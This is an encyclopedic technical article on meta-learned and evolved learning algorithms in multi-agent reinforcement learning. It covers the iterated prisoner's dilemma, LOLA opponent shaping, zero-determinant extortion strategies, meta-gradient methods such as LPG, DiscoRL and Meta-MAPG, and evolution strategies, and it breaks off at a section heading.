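# Meta-learned and evolved learning algorithms in multi-agent reinforcement learning

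## Learning rules, outer loops and the games that test them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, shifting towards actions that bring it more numerical reward. People have usually written the learning procedure by hand. In meta-reinforcement learning, a computer searches for all or part of that procedure. Most of this research appeared after 2016, and most of it concerns a single agent in an environment that does not learn. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time and each is part of the others' environment, so a search for good learners is partly a search for good ways of dealing with other learners.

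### One agent and two loops

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays many rounds with the same partner, and in each round both players either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they earn 3 points each, and if both defect, they earn 1 point each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other player earns 0. An agent's policy is the mapping from situations to action probabilities. If the agent remembers only the previous round, its policy consists of five numbers, which are its probability of cooperating in the first round and its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

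The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 usually makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.96$, a common choice for this game, a reward 17 rounds away counts about half as much as an immediate one. Multiplying the return of a long game by $1-\gamma$ turns it into an average per round, which is easier to compare with the payoffs.

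Now let the agent play a match of 20 rounds, adjust its five numbers in the light of what happened, and play again. The procedure that makes the adjustment is the update rule, and the cycle of playing and adjusting is the inner loop. A lifetime is one complete run of the inner loop, from a fresh agent to a trained one. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used training lifetimes of this shape, with a random policy at the start and 100 matches of 20 rounds. In symbols,

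$$\theta_{k+1} = f_\omega(\theta_k, D_k),$$

where $\theta_k$ is the policy in match $k$, $D_k$ the record of that match and $f_\omega$ the update rule. The meta-parameters $\omega$ define the rule. They can be a single step size, the weights of a neural network or a piece of program code.

The outer loop changes $\omega$ by running many lifetimes, giving each candidate a fitness score and moving towards candidates that score better. Some outer loops follow meta-gradients, which are derivatives taken through the learning steps. Others perturb the meta-parameters at random and compare results, or use a language model to write new code.

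Fitness has more than one reasonable definition. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that it is often the trained agent's final return, whereas Lee and colleagues count the whole lifetime. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that ignoring rewards during an initial period favours riskier exploration. When other learners are present, an agent scored only on its final return can also spend fifty matches training its partner without lowering its fitness, but under lifetime scoring it has to make up any reward it loses in those matches.

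### Four products of meta-learning

The term "meta-learning" covers methods that learn quite different things. In the most limited case, a person designs the update rule and the outer loop tunes a few of its hyperparameters, such as the step size or the discount factor.

An outer loop can also produce a good starting policy. The standard example is MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning). As Beck and colleagues describe it, MAML runs the initial policy, takes a gradient step, measures the return after that step, and then adjusts the initial policy to raise that return. In the example above, the outer loop would choose the five probabilities for the first match and leave the update rule unchanged. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) argues that this approach is weaker when other agents also learn, because their updates change the game the agent faces and the inner gradient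 step may no longer point towards an improvement.

A network can also adapt through its memory. In RL², a recurrent neural network receives its own past actions and rewards as input, and its memory carries over from one episode to the next. Its weights are fixed after training, but its behaviour still changes as its memory changes. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, say that the weights represent the learning algorithm and the memory state represents the policy. Such networks can adapt very fast on tasks like those they trained on, but Beck and colleagues warn that they may generalise poorly to other tasks.

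Finally, the product can be an explicit update rule, separate from the agent it trains. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for an entire rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. Other projects replace one component, such as the loss function or the optimiser that turns gradients into parameter changes. An explicit rule can be reused to train new agents. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, released the meta-parameters of their rule Disco103 under an open licence, so anyone can use it to train a new agent. Doing the same with a memory network is harder, because its strategy and its way of learning are stored in the same weights.

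### The five test games

Researchers studying learners with partly opposed interests repeatedly use the same few small games. The table gives one player's payoff for each combination of its own action and the other player's, on Lee and colleagues' scale.

| Game (first / second action) | Both first | First against second | Second against first | Both second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
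| Matching pennies (heads / tails), for the matcher | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken (swerve / straight) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt (stag / hare) | 4 | 0 | 3 | between 0 and 4 |

Matching pennies is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. The rest are general-sum games, in which the players' interests are neither fully aligned nor fully opposed. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In chicken, a player does best by driving straight while the other swerves, but both do worst if neither swerves. The stag hunt involves little conflict because both players do best by hunting stag together, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing, so each must trust the other to join in.

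The Coin Game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a game in which players cooperate or defect through a series of moves. A red and a blue player move about a 3×3 grid on which coins of both colours appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two players who pick up every coin they can earn zero on average, while two who take only their own colour earn a point for each coin they collect. The agent needs a neural network to play, whereas five probabilities were enough for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The original game has a single coin on the board at a time, while the version that Lee and colleagues use has one of each colour and episodes of 16 steps.

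Papers also use different payoff scales, which makes results easy to misread. Lu and colleagues, and before them Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, give −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 to a lone defector and −3 to a lone cooperator. Adding a constant and rescaling cannot convert these numbers into 3, 1, 5 and 0, because the gaps between them have different proportions. A score of −1.3 on one scale therefore has no exact equivalent on the other. The discrepancy is much larger in chicken. In the version of Lu and colleagues, each player loses 100 points in a crash, while a player who drives straight gains 1 if the opponent swerves. In the table above, a player whose opponent drives straight loses only one point by not swerving, so driving straight in that version is little evidence of how an agent would behave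 when a crash loses it 100.

### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

Write $V^i(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ for player $i$'s expected return when the two players use policies $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. A best response is a policy that maximises a player's return while the other player's policy stays fixed. If each policy is a best response to the other, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player can gain by changing alone. Exploitability measures the distance from that condition:

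$$\sum_i \Big( \max_{\theta'} V^i(\theta', \theta^{-i}) - V^i(\theta^i, \theta^{-i}) \Big),$$

where $-i$ stands for the other player. The sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. (Some authors divide it by the number of players.) In matching pennies the only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. If the matcher plays heads 60% of the time against a fair coin, the opponent can switch to always playing tails and win 0.2 points a round, so the exploitability is 0.2.

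Low exploitability almost fully describes good play in a zero-sum game, but not in a general-sum game. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium if the players meet once or for a known number of rounds, but cooperation becomes possible when they cannot foresee the end. The open-ended game has infinitely many equilibria, and Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) stress in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that these can be arbitrarily bad. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at 1 point a round, and so are two who reciprocate cooperation at 3 points. Both pairs have zero exploitability, so this measure doesn't show which equilibrium the learners have reached, which depends on how they learn.

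### Naive learners and LOLA

The simplest multi-agent learner ignores the fact that anyone else is learning. Such a naive learner treats the other player's current policy as a fixed part of the environment and takes a step uphill on its own return:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \alpha \, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

with step size $\alpha$. Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end in mutual defection, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that both cooperate half the time, whatever has happened before. Cooperating then earns 1.5 points a round on average and defecting earns 3, so the gradient points to defection. It would point the other way only if the partner answered cooperation with cooperation, and fairly strongly. Ignoring discounting, a partner who reacts to the agent's last move would have to cooperate about 43 percentage points more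 often after cooperation than after defection. Random starting policies seldom have so strong a reaction in the right direction. Both learners therefore drift towards defection, whatever reciprocity there was fades along the way, and at the end they sit in an equilibrium that neither has a reason to leave.

Foerster and colleagues ran this experiment 50 times with exact gradients. The naive pairs averaged −1.98 a round, almost exactly the −2 of mutual defection on their scale. The alternative they proposed, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), adds one term to the naive step:

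$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \alpha \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \alpha\beta \, \big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

Here $\beta$ is the step size the agent assumes its opponent uses. The factor $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ describes which changes in the opponent's policy would benefit the agent, and the mixed derivative $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ describes how the agent's policy affects the opponent's gradient. Together they push the agent towards policies that lead a self-interested opponent to learn behaviour that benefits the agent, which is called opponent shaping. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, so that the opponent's own gradient leads towards cooperation.

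Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and in 81% of cases their behaviour matched tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other side's last move). When a LOLA agent faced a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners do against each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

In its basic form, LOLA needs the opponent's parameters and payoffs. When Foerster and colleagues replaced the parameters with a model fitted to observed behaviour, the share of own-colour coins that LOLA agents picked up in the Coin Game fell from around 80% to around 60%. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead and assumes that the opponent is naive. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, point out that this assumption is false whenever two LOLA agents play each other. Each tries to steer the other's learning without accounting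 for the other doing the same, and the pair can move away from outcomes that should be stable.

### Tit-for-tat and extortion

Tit-for-tat and the five-number policy of the first example are both memory-one strategies, which depend only on the outcome of the previous round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory brings no advantage against a memory-one player, because some memory-one strategy would have produced the same scores.

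Their main discovery was stranger. When two memory-one strategies meet, the game settles into a steady pattern, and the long-run scores $s_X$ and $s_Y$ can be written as ratios of determinants. One column of the determinant depends on player X's strategy alone. By choosing that column suitably, X can make the determinant vanish and so force a linear relation between the scores, whatever Y does. Press and Dyson call these zero-determinant strategies. The extortionate ones enforce

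$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1),$$

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and $\chi$ the extortion factor. X takes $\chi$ times as much of the gain above mutual defection as Y does.

Let $\chi = 3$, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities of cooperating after (both cooperated, only Y cooperated is listed third here, so in the order: both cooperated; X cooperated alone; Y cooperated alone; both defected) are

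In Press and Dyson's example of an extortionate strategy for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, player X cooperates with probability $11/13$ after mutual cooperation, $1/2$ after cooperating alone, $7/26$ after defecting alone and $0$ after mutual defection. Suppose Y always cooperates. Then in every round either both cooperate or X defects alone. X leaves mutual cooperation with probability $2/13$ and returns to it with probability $7/26$, so in the long run X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. X's average payoff is $(7 \times 3 + 4 \times 5)/11 \approx 3.73$ and Y's is $(7 \times 3)/11 \approx 1.91$, as Press and Dyson report. Mutual defection gives each player 1, so X gains 2.73 over it and Y gains 0.91, a ratio of exactly 3.

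Y has no better reply. If Y always defects, X soon defects permanently too, and both score 1. Any improvement in Y's score raises X's score three times as much. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with $\chi = 1$, so it gives both players equal scores. X can't usefully raise $\chi$ without limit, because Y's best score falls towards 1 as $\chi$ grows, leaving Y with less reason to cooperate.

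Extortion is well suited to exploiting a naive learner, a player that climbs its own payoff gradient without considering what determines its payoffs. Press and Dyson simulated such players against a fixed extortioner with factor 5. In every run the learner reached full cooperation, where the extortioner scored 3.94 points and the learner 1.59. People can also give in to extortion. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, when games were long and subjects knew they were playing a computer, more than half of the extortionate computer players averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff.

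Extortion fares much worse against itself. If both players enforce the relation above with $\chi > 1$, the only scores that satisfy both relations are 1 and 1. This is a serious handicap in a population where successful strategies spread and meet their own copies. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) raises this objection, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* likewise reports that extortionate strategies do not dominate evolving populations.

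Suppose a strategy plays a fraction $n$ of its games against compliant learners and the rest against copies of itself, and that the learners end up cooperating fully whichever strategy they face. Tit-for-tat earns 3 against both kinds of opponent. The extortioner with factor 3 averages $3.73n + (1-n)$, which exceeds 3 only when $n$ is above roughly 73%. A learner that could extort the compliant learners and cooperate with its copies would outscore both strategies. An outer loop selects only on a learner's own long-run score, which leaves open which of these behaviours will result.

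## Meta-gradients, which differentiate through an agent's learning

If every step of the inner loop is differentiable, the chain rule gives how a small change in the meta-parameters affects the trained policy's return. An outer loop can use this meta-gradient to improve an update rule, much as ordinary gradient ascent improves a policy.

### One learning step, then many

Take a lifetime with a single update, $\theta_1 = f_\omega(\theta_0, D_0)$, and let the fitness be the return of the updated policy. Then

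$$\frac{dV(\theta_1)}{d\omega} = \nabla V(\theta_1)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial f_\omega(\theta_0, D_0)}{\partial \omega}.$$

The second factor measures how the meta-parameters moved the policy, and the first measures what that movement was worth.

Suppose the policy is a single number $\theta$ with return $V(\theta) = -(\theta-1)^2$, and the only meta-parameter is the step size $\alpha$ of gradient ascent. At $\theta = 0$ the slope of the return is 2, so a step size of 0.1 takes the policy to 0.2. The new policy moves by 2 for each unit of $\alpha$, and at 0.2 the return still rises with slope 1.6. The meta-gradient is therefore $1.6 \times 2 = 3.2$, which is positive, so the outer loop raises the step size. If it adds 0.01 times the meta-gradient, $\alpha$ becomes 0.132, and the next agent, again starting at $\theta = 0$, reaches 0.264 and a return of about −0.54 instead of −0.64. Further repetitions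 bring $\alpha$ towards 0.5, where a single update reaches the best policy and the meta-gradient is zero.

In a longer lifetime the meta-parameters act at every update, and each early effect passes through all the later ones. Write $z_k = d\theta_k/d\omega$ for the accumulated effect, which starts at zero. Then

$$z_{k+1} = A_k z_k + B_k, \qquad A_k = \frac{\partial f_\omega}{\partial \theta_k}, \qquad B_k = \frac{\partial f_\omega}{\partial \omega},$$

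and after $K$ updates

$$\frac{dV(\theta_K)}{d\omega} = \nabla V(\theta_K)^{\top} \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \Big( \prod_{j=i+1}^{K-1} A_j \Big) B_i .$$

Each $A_j$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new policy parameters with respect to the old ones. For gradient ascent it equals $I + \alpha \nabla^2 V(\theta_j)$, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) derive in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. In the example it is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. A second update therefore keeps 80% of the first one's effect and adds its own, giving $z_2 = 0.8 \times 2 + 1.6 = 3.2$. After both updates the policy is at 0.36, where the slope is 1.28, so the meta-gradient is about 4.1.

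### From discount factors to whole update rules

In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) applied the idea to the discount factor $\gamma$ and to $\lambda$, which sets how far a learner relies on observed rewards rather than on its own estimates of future reward. Researchers usually fix both numbers in advance. During its single lifetime, the agent would update its policy on one batch of experience, measure the new policy on another, and use the result to adjust $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. The measurement used a fixed reference discount factor so that adjusting $\gamma$ would not change the standard for judging the policy. In the Atari runs, the agent dropped the term $A_k z_k$, which takes a lot of computation, and so counted only the immediate effect of each adjustment.

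The agents trained on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each and were scored on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. When games started from positions in human play, tuning $\gamma$ by meta-gradient raised the median score from 144% to 233%. Much of that gain was possible without meta-gradients, since fixing $\gamma$ at 0.995 instead of 0.99 gave 212%. Against this stronger baseline, tuning $\gamma$ reached 268% and tuning both numbers reached 293%. The agent also needed the current $\gamma$ as an input, because its value estimates went out of date whenever $\gamma$ changed. Without that input it scored 183%, worse than the 212% baseline.

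Two years later, *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) replaced the tuned numbers with a neural network that computes the whole target of the agent's update. Like those numbers, the network was learned within a single lifetime. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) instead sought a rule that other agents could reuse, which it called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG).

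LPG is a recurrent network that runs backwards through the agent's recent experience. At each time step it receives the reward, whether the episode has ended, the discount factor, the probability that the agent gave to its chosen action, and the agent's predictions for the current and next states. Each prediction is a vector of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. LPG outputs a target for the prediction vector and a number that determines how strongly to raise or lower the probability of the chosen action. Because LPG never receives the observation or the identity of the action, the same rule can be used in games with different screens and controls.

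The outer loop trained LPG over many parallel lifetimes in small grid worlds and in chains of states with delayed rewards. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports that the prediction vector came to encode expected future reward, which a value function estimates in hand-designed algorithms. LPG performed much better than a variant that kept a conventional value function and learned only how to change the policy. It also beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of its training environments, and learned to play a number of Atari games after meta-training only on toy problems. Researchers still had to choose settings such as the learning rate for each new environment.

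### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, the project that produced Disco103, applied the same approach on a much larger scale. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, describes its meta-network as a teacher. It takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. As in LPG, some of the predictions have no predefined meaning. Oh and colleagues (2025) found that these predictions came to carry information about what would happen a moderate time ahead, including large rewards and how random the agent's policy would soon be.

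Oh and colleagues ran hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment and all learning from the same meta-network. They trained the meta-network with a meta-gradient computed from the agents' performance. According to Gaspard, each agent ran for between 20 and 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. The agents never played one another, so no agent's learning changed what another agent faced, though Oh and colleagues call them a population.

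They first ran the search on the 57 Atari games, which produced a rule named Disco57. A blog post, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives the rule's Atari score from the *Nature* paper as an interquartile mean of 13.86, higher than the scores of the earlier hand-designed rules. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results, and the scale again sets random play at 0 and a human tester at 1. Disco57 was scored on the same games used for meta-training, although the agents started from scratch.

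A general rule is better tested on games that played no part in the search. Oh and colleagues applied Disco57 without further meta-training to ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and to DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then produced a second rule, Disco103, by adding these games and tasks to the training environments, and tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or exceeded the best existing methods across these benchmarks, and that the rules improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

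The search for Disco103 used 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores for 60 hours. Gaspard later tested the finished rule on six tasks, using simple networks trained for 4 million steps. DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015, had the higher average score on four. Disco103 scored higher on the other two, with 874 against 409 in Qbert and 441 against 389 in Seaquest. The test used five agents per task and much smaller networks than the original search, so it is weak evidence against the large-scale results, but it gives anyone training small agents a reason to compare the rule with an older algorithm.

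None of this training involved a partner that was also learning. Luo and Li (2026) say in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* that Disco103 does not account for how an agent's behaviour changes its partner's next update.

### A second learner

Suppose now that an opponent is also climbing its own return $V^2$, with step size $\beta$. The outer loop chooses the agent's starting policy $\theta^1_0$, both players update once, and the fitness is $V^1(\theta^1_1, \theta^2_1)$. The starting policy affects this fitness by two routes:

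$$\frac{dV^1}{d\theta^1_0} = \Big(\frac{d\theta^1_1}{d\theta^1_0}\Big)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \Big(\frac{d\theta^2_1}{d\theta^1_0}\Big)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1, \qquad \frac{d\theta^2_1}{d\theta^1_0} = \beta\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2 .$$

The first term would also appear with a lone learner. The extra term passes through the opponent's update and contains the mixed derivative that LOLA uses. Liu and colleagues fit LOLA, discount-factor tuning and LPG into one framework. For LOLA, the agent's own policy serves as the meta-parameters and the opponent is the inner learner. If the outer loop changes an update rule instead of a starting policy, it affects the opponent one update later, because the rule must first change the agent's policy, which the opponent then responds to.

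Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, show what goes wrong without the extra term. In their example the agent chooses a number $x$ and earns $xy$, while the opponent chooses $y$ and earns $-xy$. Let both use a step size of 0.1 and let the opponent start at $y = 1$. After one update the agent is at $x + 0.1$ and the opponent at $1 - 0.1x$, so the agent earns

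$$(x + 0.1)(1 - 0.1x).$$

The best starting point is $x = 4.95$, which earns about 2.55. An outer loop that treats the opponent's new policy as fixed keeps raising $x$ while $1 - 0.1x$ is positive. It stops at $x = 10$, where the agent earns nothing, which is worse than the 0.1 it would have earned at $x = 0$. When Kim and colleagues ran the game with randomly drawn opponents, meta-training without the extra term likewise made the agent's results worse, while the full gradient led to a winning strategy.

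### Meta-MAPG

Their method, Meta-MAPG (meta-multiagent policy gradient), extends the calculation to several updates and to sampled play. The players complete a batch of episodes, all update by policy gradient, and play again. The outer loop adjusts the agent's starting policy to raise the sum of its returns after the updates. For the return $G$ of the episode $\tau_n$ played after $n$ updates, the gradient is

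$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ G(\tau_n) \Big( \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(\tau_0 \mid \theta^1_0)}_{\text{current policy}} + \underbrace{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \nabla \log \pi(\tau_m \mid \theta^1_m)}_{\text{own learning}} + \underbrace{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \nabla \log \pi(\tau_m \mid \theta^2_m)}_{\text{peer learning}} \Big) \Big],$$

where every $\nabla$ is a derivative with respect to $\theta^1_0$. The own-learning term credits the starting policy for the later policies that the agent itself will reach from it. The peer-learning term credits it for the policies that the opponent will learn in response. An earlier method, Meta-PG, has own learning without peer learning, and LOLA has the reverse.

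In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kim and colleagues sampled opponents that began either mostly cooperative or mostly defecting and then learned by policy gradient. Agents trained by the comparison methods tended to defect at once. This brought high reward in the first batch, but the opponents soon learned to defect too. The Meta-MAPG agent cooperated in the first batch and then took advantage of the opponent as it moved towards cooperation. Its summed reward was 13.77, compared with 6.13 for Meta-PG. Against kinds of opponent not seen in meta-training, the gap was narrower, at 11.12 to 7.60.

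The agent also gave up early reward for later gains in rock-paper-scissors, losing slightly in the first two batches and winning considerably more in the next six. The other methods won early, but their opponents then moved to the equilibrium of playing each action a third of the time. Removing either learning term lowered the agent's performance.

The peer-learning term made little difference in a cooperative task where one agent controlled the front legs of a simulated running robot and the other controlled the back legs. The agents shared a reward, so the partner's learning already served the agent's interests. In these experiments, shaping helped mainly when the agents' interests conflicted, and in the prisoner's dilemma it helped the agent exploit its opponents. These opponents were naive learners, and returns declined over successive updates as they learned that defecting gave them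 higher rewards. If the fitness had covered a longer lifetime, betraying them would have lowered the agent's score more.

### Why long lifetimes are hard

The product of Jacobians is the method's weak point. In the one-number example, each update multiplied earlier effects by 0.8. If the return curved upwards, with a second derivative of 1, the factor would be 1.1, and an early change would grow about 13,800-fold over 100 updates, the length of the training lifetimes that Lee and colleagues use. With a factor of 0.9, it would shrink to less than a thirty-thousandth of its size, leaving the outer loop with almost no information about the early part of the lifetime.

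Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, differentiated through a learned optimiser that was training a small network to recognise handwritten digits. For some settings of the optimiser, the variance of the meta-gradient grew exponentially with the number of training steps. Averaging over $N$ samples reduces the error only by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so the number of samples needed to offset this growth soon becomes impractical. Other settings gave well-behaved gradients, so the problem depends on where the search is. The researchers had picked the direction they plotted out of ten because it showed the instability clearly. An earlier paper, *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), shows that training can be sensitive to very small changes in the learning rate, with runs at rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 drifting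 apart as the number of steps increased.

Two learners can together make small changes grow with each update, even if neither would do so alone. Suppose one player chooses $x$ and receives $xy$, while the other chooses $y$ and receives $-xy$. Each player's return is linear in its own number, so with the other player's number fixed, an update leaves a small change in its own number the same size. But when both players learn, the joint update takes $(x, y)$ to $(x + \alpha y,\; y - \alpha x)$, which multiplies the size of any small change by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, or about 1.1 for a step size of 0.46. Lee and colleagues say they use a likelihood-ratio estimator, which does not differentiate through the learning, because of this compounding through the opponent's learning.

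### Truncation, noise and access to the opponent

When agents have long lifetimes, the outer loop usually differentiates through only a short window of updates and ignores their effects beyond it. LPG truncates the calculation in this way because the full version would not fit in memory. Truncation biases the meta-gradient, which is especially a problem when other agents learn, because training a partner receives no credit if the reward comes after the window ends.

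In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) measured how bias and variance change with the number of updates the meta-gradient differentiates through. In one experiment, agents chose among options with unknown payoffs, and the outer loop tuned one learning rate for the early part of the lifetime and another for the late part. Longer windows of updates generally reduced the bias, though not steadily, and the variance rose fast. The unbiased estimate, which covered the whole lifetime, had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than the estimate from a one-update window. In a grid world whose rewards changed over time, the length of the window largely determined which solution the outer loop reached.

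Part of this variance arises because changing a policy also changes the experience that the agent collects and learns from, an effect the derivation above left out by holding the experience $D_k$ fixed. An unbiased estimate needs a further term for this effect, the sampling correction, which most meta-gradient methods omit. Collecting more experience per update makes the correction noisier, because every episode in the batch influences all the later policies. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that none of the estimators they tried, including evolution strategies, was good enough for training complex update rules. DiscoRL has since trained a large neural rule with meta-gradients, but this took a great deal of computation and engineering, including methods for recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

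Researchers also disagree about which gradient is correct. Liu and colleagues assume a learner that follows its exact expected gradient, for which the usual software computes biased second derivatives. Vuorio and colleagues object that real agents update on finite samples. For such agents, ordinary differentiation through the sampled update is correct, and proposed corrections, such as the DiCE estimator used in later versions of LOLA, introduce bias. The two positions are mathematically compatible because they describe different learners. In opponent shaping, choosing between them means assuming either that the opponent takes exact steps or that it takes noisy ones.

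Like LOLA's extra term, the peer-learning term also requires the opponent's parameters and payoffs and a differentiable form of its learning rule, which more computation cannot supply. Kim and colleagues' method needs the parameters only during meta-training, after which the agent adapts from its own observations and rewards. When they instead estimated the parameters from the opponent's observed actions, the estimates were noisy, and the agent earned less than with the true parameters but more than under Meta-PG. If an opponent's learning rule is unknown or is a program with no useful derivatives, the outer loop cannot calculate the term exactly, but it can still run the lifetimes and compare their scores.

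## Evolution strategies and other searches without derivatives

An outer loop that works from scores alone needs a way to turn them into better meta-parameters.

### Estimating a slope from scores

Suppose an update rule has a single meta-parameter, currently 0.5. The outer loop trains one agent with the value 0.6 and another with 0.4, and they score 2.2 and 1.8 over their lifetimes. The estimated slope is $(2.2-1.8)/0.2 = 2.0$, so the outer loop raises the meta-parameter.

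Many rules have thousands of meta-parameters, and testing each one separately would take thousands of pairs. Evolution strategies (ES) shift them all at once in a random direction and average over many directions. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, use the estimator

$$\nabla_\omega\, \mathbb{E}\big[F(\omega+\sigma\epsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\omega+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big] \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\omega+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i .$$

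Here $\omega$ is the vector of current meta-parameters and $F$ is the fitness. The vector $\epsilon$ holds one random number per meta-parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbations, and the population size $n$ is the number of altered copies. For small $\sigma$, the fitness of a copy is roughly $F(\omega) + \sigma\,\epsilon^{\top}\nabla F(\omega)$. Multiplying by $\epsilon/\sigma$ and averaging removes the first term, because $\epsilon$ is zero on average, and leaves the gradient.

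Salimans and colleagues test each perturbation together with its opposite, as in the example above, where $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 1$. This cancels whatever the two copies' scores have in common. They also replace scores with ranks, so that one extreme result cannot dominate an update. But in games with very uneven payoffs, ranking hides how far apart the scores are. In the version of chicken where a crash loses 100 points, for example, a rule that often crashes is only recorded as last.

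The left-hand side of the formula is the gradient of a blurred fitness, which is the average of the original fitness around $\omega$. Blurring helps when the fitness has jumps. If it jumps from 0 to 1 at $\omega = 0.5$, the derivative at 0.45 is zero, but copies at 0.55 and 0.35 score 1 and 0, which gives a slope of 5. Blurring also favours meta-parameters whose neighbours work well, because a peak much narrower than $\sigma$ hardly raises the average.

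### Perturbing the updates instead

The likelihood-ratio gradient applies the same idea to the rule's output. Suppose that after match $k$ the rule proposes a change $y_k$ to the policy. The outer loop adds noise, so the agent actually makes the change $y_k + \sigma\epsilon_k$, and the lifetime continues. The contribution of this update to the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,(G_k - b_k)\; \epsilon_k^{\top}\, \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial \omega},$$

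where $G_k$ is the return from the later matches and $b_k$ is a baseline, such as the average return in comparable lifetimes. If the noise made the agent more cooperative than the rule proposed and the later return beat the baseline, the outer loop changes the rule to propose more cooperation in that situation. The only derivative in this estimator, which Lee and colleagues use, is that of the rule's output with respect to its own weights.

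Each update gets its own credit. ES can't provide this because it perturbs the rule once and receives one score for the whole lifetime. The drawback is that noise enters at every update. Salimans and colleagues make a similar comparison between adding noise to an agent's actions and adding it to its parameters. When the actions are noisy, the variance of the gradient estimate grows almost linearly with the number of steps, unless discounting or a value estimate shortens the effective horizon. Adding noise to the parameters instead avoids this source of growth.

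### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of separate candidates. It scores them, discards some, and replaces these with randomly altered copies of the survivors, sometimes mixing two parents. In the first example, it would keep 0.6, drop 0.4 and try random variations on 0.6, while ES would use both scores to compute a direction. Because a genetic algorithm doesn't need to average candidates, it can search among things that have no sensible average, such as programs. One genetic algorithm found a way to exploit LOLA learners.

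Selection also favors candidates that score well by luck. If 64 equally good candidates have scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2, the top scorer will look almost 0.5 better than it is. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a search over symbolic loss functions. The search removes the oldest candidates instead of the worst, so an algorithm lasts only if it keeps scoring well when retrained. When started from scratch, the search rediscovered DQN.

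### Opponents as black boxes

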